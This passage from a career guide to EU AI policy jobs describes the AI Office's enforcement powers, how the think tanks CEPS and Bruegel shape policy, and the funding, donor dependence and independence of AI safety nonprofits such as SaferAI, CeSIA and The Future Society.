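An institute like the German or British one can find a danger but cannot make a company act on it. Wählisch points out that the UK institute depends on companies' cooperation even to get access to their models. The AI Office has a stronger legal position, and its staff work on decisions that nonprofits can only try to influence.

A case might start with a request for documents, such as a company's own safety tests. The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. If the documents aren't enough, officials can demand access to the model, including its source code, and evaluate it themselves or appoint outside experts to do it. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict the model or take it off the market. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings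 and let it respond. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, so the Commission has to be able to defend every step there.

A junior official may draft the questions in an information request, check the answers against the Code of Practice or help design a test. A well-chosen question can bring out facts that no nonprofit could obtain. The work also directly affects companies, even if nobody outside learns who did it.

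The junior doesn't decide what happens next, though. A draft goes to the head of unit and often to a director and the lawyers, any of whom can change or stop it. The Commission as a whole is responsible for fines, so political considerations can influence the final decision. A junior who disagrees can argue internally but can't take the case to a newspaper. EU staff may not disclose unpublished information from their work, and they must notify their employer before publishing anything about the EU's activities. Someone who wants to argue publicly for stricter rules will find this frustrating.

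Staff numbers limit the Office as well. The UK institute, which is not a regulator, has more than 250 people, according to Bitkom, about six times as many as the Office's safety unit. A small unit can't investigate every problem, so a junior's view of which ones deserve attention may count for more than their grade suggests.

### How CEPS and Bruegel exert influence

CEPS often gets involved early in the process because the Commission pays it to answer a question. Before proposing the AI Act in 2021, the Commission paid CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, to study what the planned rules would cost companies. It used the results in its impact assessment, the document in which it justifies a new law. When critics used the estimates to claim that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion, CEPS researchers published a rebuttal.

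This influence is easier to trace than the nonprofits', since the Commission ordered the work and then used it. But the Commission also chose the question, so a CEPS researcher could show that a rule was cheaper than companies feared, while a nonprofit could argue for a rule the Commission hadn't thought of. A junior researcher on such a study would typically search the literature, help with interviews and check the calculations.

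Bruegel depends more on the strength of its economic arguments and on its access to economic policymakers. Its researchers regularly present papers at informal meetings of EU finance ministers, whose governments would have to help pay for something like a CERN for AI. In October 2024 Bruegel's Bertin Martens argued that Europe would do better to build and use AI applications than to spend public money on catching up with American companies at the frontier. The Centre for Future Generations was proposing nearly the opposite.

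A year later the Commission presented its Apply AI strategy, which promotes the use of AI in industry and public services. Von der Leyen had promised that strategy in July 2024, three months before Martens's paper and in the same programme as the European AI Research Council, so Bruegel may only have given officials better arguments for something they already intended to do. A junior there would probably help by finding data for such arguments, such as how many European firms use AI and what they gain from it.

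## Who pays, and how far outsiders trust the work

The nonprofits rely mostly on donations, so a junior's job can depend on what one or two foundations decide. The largest donor's share of income and the runway, meaning how long existing funds would last at the present rate of spending, help a candidate judge that risk before signing. Donors also matter later, because officials and future employers may ask who paid for the work.

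### Reading an employer's accounts

German lobbyists, including KIRA, have to publish their larger donors in the Lobbyregister, which gives the amounts in bands. KIRA received €170,001–180,000 in donations in 2025, of which €110,001–120,000 came from the GTR Foundation, so GTR's share was between 61% and 71%. GTR and two smaller donors, Reinhard Wiesemann and the Mercator foundation, together gave at least 83%.

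Without the GTR Foundation, KIRA would have had €50,000–70,000 for the year, roughly the cost of one analyst. It received no public grants above €10,000. Anyone with an offer from KIRA should ask how long the foundation has committed to funding it.

The Future Society is an American charity, so its US tax returns are public, and ProPublica's *Future Society Inc* republishes the main figures. In 2024, it received 95.8% of its revenue from contributions and spent $1.93 million. It ended the year with net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $3.63 million, enough to cover about 23 months of spending at the 2024 rate (3.63 ÷ 1.93 = 1.88 years). This runway has grown quickly from earlier years.

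| End of year | Spending that year | Net assets | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $725,000 | $156,000 | 3 months |
| 2022 | $1.08 million | $1.17 million | 13 months |
| 2023 | $1.19 million | $2.15 million | 22 months |
| 2024 | $1.93 million | $3.63 million | 23 months |

The 23-month estimate may be too optimistic. Donors may have tied some of the money to particular projects, in which case it can't pay for other jobs. The full tax return lists restricted and unrestricted assets separately. Spending also rose by 61% in 2024, and if it rose as fast again in 2025, the $3.63 million would last only 14 months. But the calculation assumes no new income, which is unlikely for an organisation that had a surplus of about $1 million or more in each of the last three years shown.

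In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations spent €7.28 million on an income of €5.58 million and drew the remaining €1.70 million, 23% of its spending, from reserves. The Centre describes this as planned. These figures include the AI team that has since left for Arq, so they are a poor guide to either organisation's current budget. The annual report doesn't give the remaining reserves, but a candidate can look for them in the financial form that the Centre publishes as a Dutch charity.

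The Centre for Future Generations got its first funding from two foundations, Dreamery and Tanka, which covers its baseline costs for five years, according to its *Our funding*. Those years could end in 2026 or 2028, depending on whether they began with the Centre's first governance plan in 2021 or its Belgian association in 2023. The Centre is looking for other donors and wants to stay at its present size for now, so it may not create many new posts soon.

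A short runway is less worrying when income is steady, and reserves matter most when income comes from a few large gifts. The European Policy Centre, a general think tank, had an income of €5.82 million in 2025 and a surplus of under €15,000, according to its *Financing*. Its equity of €1.69 million would cover about three and a half months of spending. That is a much shorter runway than The Future Society's, but the European Policy Centre balanced its budget.

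### SaferAI, CeSIA, Pour Demain and Arq

SaferAI does not publish a full list of its funders. Its Manifund grant page mentions several institutional and private donors from the AI safety field and adds that it may be able to name more in private. When Adam Gleave awarded the grant described earlier, SaferAI's executive director was taking no salary and living on other grants. SaferAI wanted another $300,000, partly to pay the director a salary.

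The missing donor names matter more at SaferAI than they would elsewhere, because it rates AI companies. Readers of the ratings can't check whether a donor has a financial interest in one of those companies. A candidate with an offer could reasonably ask to see the donor list.

CeSIA planned to spend $338,000 in its first 12 months: $212,000 on salaries, $74,000 on programmes and $52,000 on general costs. It had raised $150,000 when it published the plan. The salary budget covered the equivalent of six full-time staff, or about $35,000 each. Current pay may be higher.

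In December 2025, CeSIA was still raising money at short notice. It asked for at least $150,000 in *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* (2025), partly to pay the two leads of a diplomatic campaign planned for the first half of 2026, while it finalised funding from institutions. With a month to go, the page showed no pledges. CeSIA was hiring for three posts the following May, so some of the institutional money had probably arrived.

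Pour Demain and Arq are harder to assess because their budgets and donor lists aren't easy to find. The EU's Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that lobby the EU institutions, is worth checking because nonprofits in it must declare their budget and name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of that budget. Arq is so new that its first full year of accounts may not appear until 2027.

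### Shared funders

At least two of the seven nonprofits share a large donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose evaluators recommend grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations of $311,000 for SaferAI and $336,000 for The Future Society. More than a third of SaferAI's amount depended on other donors matching it.

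Support for both organisations depended on very few people. The six evaluators on the fund's main panel recommended nothing for either. All the money for The Future Society and nearly all of SaferAI's came from a three-person panel focused on freedom. A change of evaluators could therefore affect both grants at once, even if Tallinn gave as much as before.

The Future Society could cope without Tallinn's grant, which equals about a tenth of its 2024 revenue. SaferAI publishes no comparable total, so it is unclear how much it depends on his money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to announce $20–40 million in new grants during autumn 2026, so candidates can check whether both organisations are among the recipients again.

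CeSIA, Pour Demain, KIRA and the Centre for Future Generations are not among the 2025 recommendations. They may still share other donors, since the funding of three of the seven (SaferAI, Pour Demain and Arq) is largely unknown. A fall in technology shares could also hurt several separate donors at once, because much of the money for AI safety comes from people who made their fortunes in technology. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with its charitable fund, AI safety groups lost grants they had been counting on.

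### SaferAI's contract with the AI Office

SaferAI also earns money from the regulator it advises. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (February 2026), an announcement by the American nonprofit FAR.AI, named SaferAI as a partner in a three-year contract with the AI Office. The consortium studies whether AI models could help people produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It will run workshops with the Office, suggest thresholds for dangerous capabilities, build tests and try to get models to misbehave.

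The announcement does not list any amounts. A forum post from the previous summer, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, probably refers to the same tender. That money covered several subjects, and SaferAI is one of several partners in one of them, so its share must be far smaller than €9.08M.

The contract benefits juniors because it gives SaferAI some income that doesn't depend on donors and lets its staff work closely with the AI Office without passing an EU exam. It is also a sign of trust, because the group had to win a public tender. But some of the work will presumably stay confidential, so a junior on this project may have less to publish than colleagues.

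The contract also makes SaferAI's independence easier to question. If it hopes to win the next tender, it has a reason to soften its criticism of the AI Office. It also gains if the Office sends more testing to outside experts, though it might recommend that anyway. The companies it rates may object that it helps set the thresholds for their models. SaferAI could address much of this by publishing the contract's value and keeping staff who work on the contract away from the ratings.

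The partners also know each other well. FAR.AI, SecureBio and GovAI, which all work on the contract, were on Tallinn's 2025 list too. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, had awarded SaferAI its Manifund grant. Gleave declared no significant relationship with SaferAI's team at the time, and nothing suggests otherwise. Still, the field is so small that a funder can later become a business partner.

### Who pays the general think tanks and the AI Office

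CEPS probably depends far more on EU money than SaferAI does. In 2025 CEPS got about 46% of its income from EU institutions, mostly through research grants and tenders. Foundations provided 16%, members 14%, projects for private organisations 12%, events 7%, and national governments and international bodies 6%. A junior employee there is less exposed to any single donor, but still depends on colleagues winning the next bid.

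CEPS's corporate members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, all of which have a direct interest in how the EU regulates AI. They pay €15,000 or €30,000 a year. Projects for private organisations, membership fees and events together make up 32% of CEPS's income. Corporate money from these sources can't exceed that share, and many members, including the Centre for Future Generations, are embassies, universities or charities rather than companies.

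Bruegel says most of its income comes from subscriptions paid by member states and companies, which fund the institute as a whole rather than particular studies. Its annual report lists what each contributor paid. None of the seven nonprofits is known to publish as much detail about every donor.

The three organisations with published rules protect their independence in different ways.

| | Limits on funding | Who influences the research |
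|---|---|---|
| CEPS | No member may provide more than 2.5% of annual income | Researchers and clients; members can comment on priorities |
| Bruegel | All companies pay the same €50,000 a year; states pay by size | Researchers choose topics, partly after talking to members; the board approves the programme |
| Centre for Future Generations | No main funding from governments or companies; nothing from political parties | Staff propose the strategy; a board chaired by a co-founder and donor oversees it |

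The 2.5% limit at CEPS applies to each member, so a whole industry can still provide much more. At Bruegel, an outside committee reviews the institute's work every three years, but the members who fund the institute appoint the committee (*Review Task Force Report 2025*, Bruegel, 2025). Bruegel takes no institutional positions and attributes the views in each paper to its authors alone (Bruegel, 2025), so a junior employee can publish a finding that a member dislikes without first getting the whole institute to agree.

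Steven Schuurman chairs the board of the Centre for Future Generations, and his Dreamery Foundation provided part of its first funding. The Centre would like to reach a point where no donor provides most of its income but expects this to take time, which suggests that one donor still does. Dreamery has also supported pro-climate and pro-European parties. To its credit, the Centre publishes this itself, but a politician from a rival party may still hold it against the Centre's staff.

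The AI Office has no donors, but its planned posts depend on a budget that the Parliament and the Council agree each year. Someone who already has a contract is fairly safe until it ends, but people waiting for an offer or a renewal are at greater risk.

### Signs of outside trust

Disclosing funders lets outsiders judge a donor's influence, but it doesn't show that the research is good. Recognition by other experts is better evidence of that, if they were free to withhold it and had something to lose.

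Awards and testimonials are weak evidence that a nonprofit's findings are reliable. The organisation On Think Tanks included the Centre for Future Generations in its 100 Think Tanks to Watch in 2025, alongside Bruegel and the European Policy Centre. The Centre's annual report quotes praise from Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss. This shows that people in Brussels know the Centre, but the Centre chose the quotes, and neither the list nor the praise involved checking its findings.

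Joint publications are more convincing evidence of trust. The best example is *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Europe report that the Centre co-owns. Of its 11 authors, four worked at the Centre, three at the American think tank RAND, and four at universities and research institutes, including MIT and Cambridge. The team reviewed about 300 publications and recommended that the Commission's president order a report on how Europe should prepare for AGI. RAND risked its reputation by publishing the team's work, which it had no need to do for an organisation it didn't trust.

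RAND isn't a complete outsider, though, because its technology and security centre was on Tallinn's 2025 list for about $1 million. A joint report with an institute that has no such funding would be stronger evidence.

The Centre can still point to the report, but at least three of the Centre's four authors on it now work at Arq. This is good news for junior staff, because named authors keep the credit when they change jobs. Candidates may want to ask at interview whether junior staff are named as authors or only in the acknowledgements.

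CeSIA has relied more on well-known supporters. It helped lead a call for international "red lines", limits that AI should never cross, signed by 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former heads of state. Such names help an organisation gain access to the United Nations, but the signatories supported a short statement and didn't review CeSIA's research. In 2026 CeSIA also ran a consultation with the Paris Peace Forum on research into AI safety and cybersecurity (*Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research*). This is better evidence of its standing with an established French organisation.

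### Criticism of the money

Several of the nonprofits have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to determine how money and careers can do the most good. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, supports a programme at the Centre for Future Generations. CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences, a French group whose director had co-founded the movement's French branch.

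The best-known criticism of such funding comes from the United States. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, was paying for AI advisers in Congress through a fellowship. Critics argued that these advisers drew attention away from present harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, and that their proposals could favour the biggest AI companies. People in Brussels know this argument and a junior employee there will probably hear it, though the American case doesn't show that the same happens in Brussels.

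In its first funding appeal, CeSIA noted that people in France who work on AI ethics and those who work on AI safety were already somewhat divided, and that its own work could make this worse. Its answer was to invite both sides to the same debates.

Defenders of the funding reply that few governments or companies pay for work on severe risks, so without these donors much of it wouldn't happen. They can also point out that the strictest rules in the AI Act apply to the largest models, so it is odd to accuse supporters of those rules of helping the leading companies. Both replies are reasonable, but neither answers the concern that a few wealthy people can decide which risks get a full-time advocate in Brussels. Tallinn's case is particularly delicate because he also led the first large funding round, in 2021, for Anthropic, one of the companies SaferAI rates. SaferAI should expect questions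 about this, though it isn't evidence that he has influenced a rating.

General think tanks face the opposite complaint. In *The Lobby Network* (2021), the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised the links between large technology companies and Brussels think tanks. The main worry is that researchers avoid questions their members would dislike, more than that a company buys a particular conclusion. CEPS and Bruegel can point to their funding rules, and CEPS to the small share that any one member pays. Those rules make open pressure unlikely, but outsiders can't easily tell which studies researchers never proposed.

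### How the name reads to the next employer

There seems to be no survey of how Brussels recruiters view these organisations, so this is partly guesswork. The AI Office is unlikely to hold a job at SaferAI against an applicant, since it has hired SaferAI itself. Other nonprofits in the field will see such a job as a clear advantage. A national ministry or a company may never have heard of SaferAI or KIRA, and will look at what the applicant has written instead.

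A nonprofit's name on a CV could hurt an applicant if the employer associates it with a campaign. A trade association may see a former CeSIA employee as an opponent, and a digital rights group may suspect that someone from an organisation with ties to effective altruism cares little about present harms. Applicants can reduce this risk by publishing work on a practical subject that both kinds of employer find useful, such as incident reporting. CEPS raises fewer such doubts, although a group that campaigns against large technology companies may ask about CEPS's members.

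The Commission checks its recruits more formally. They have to declare interests that could affect their independence, and the Commission can keep them off certain files. Someone who has rated AI companies at SaferAI might have to stay out of a case against one of them. It helps to keep a record of one's projects and who paid for each.
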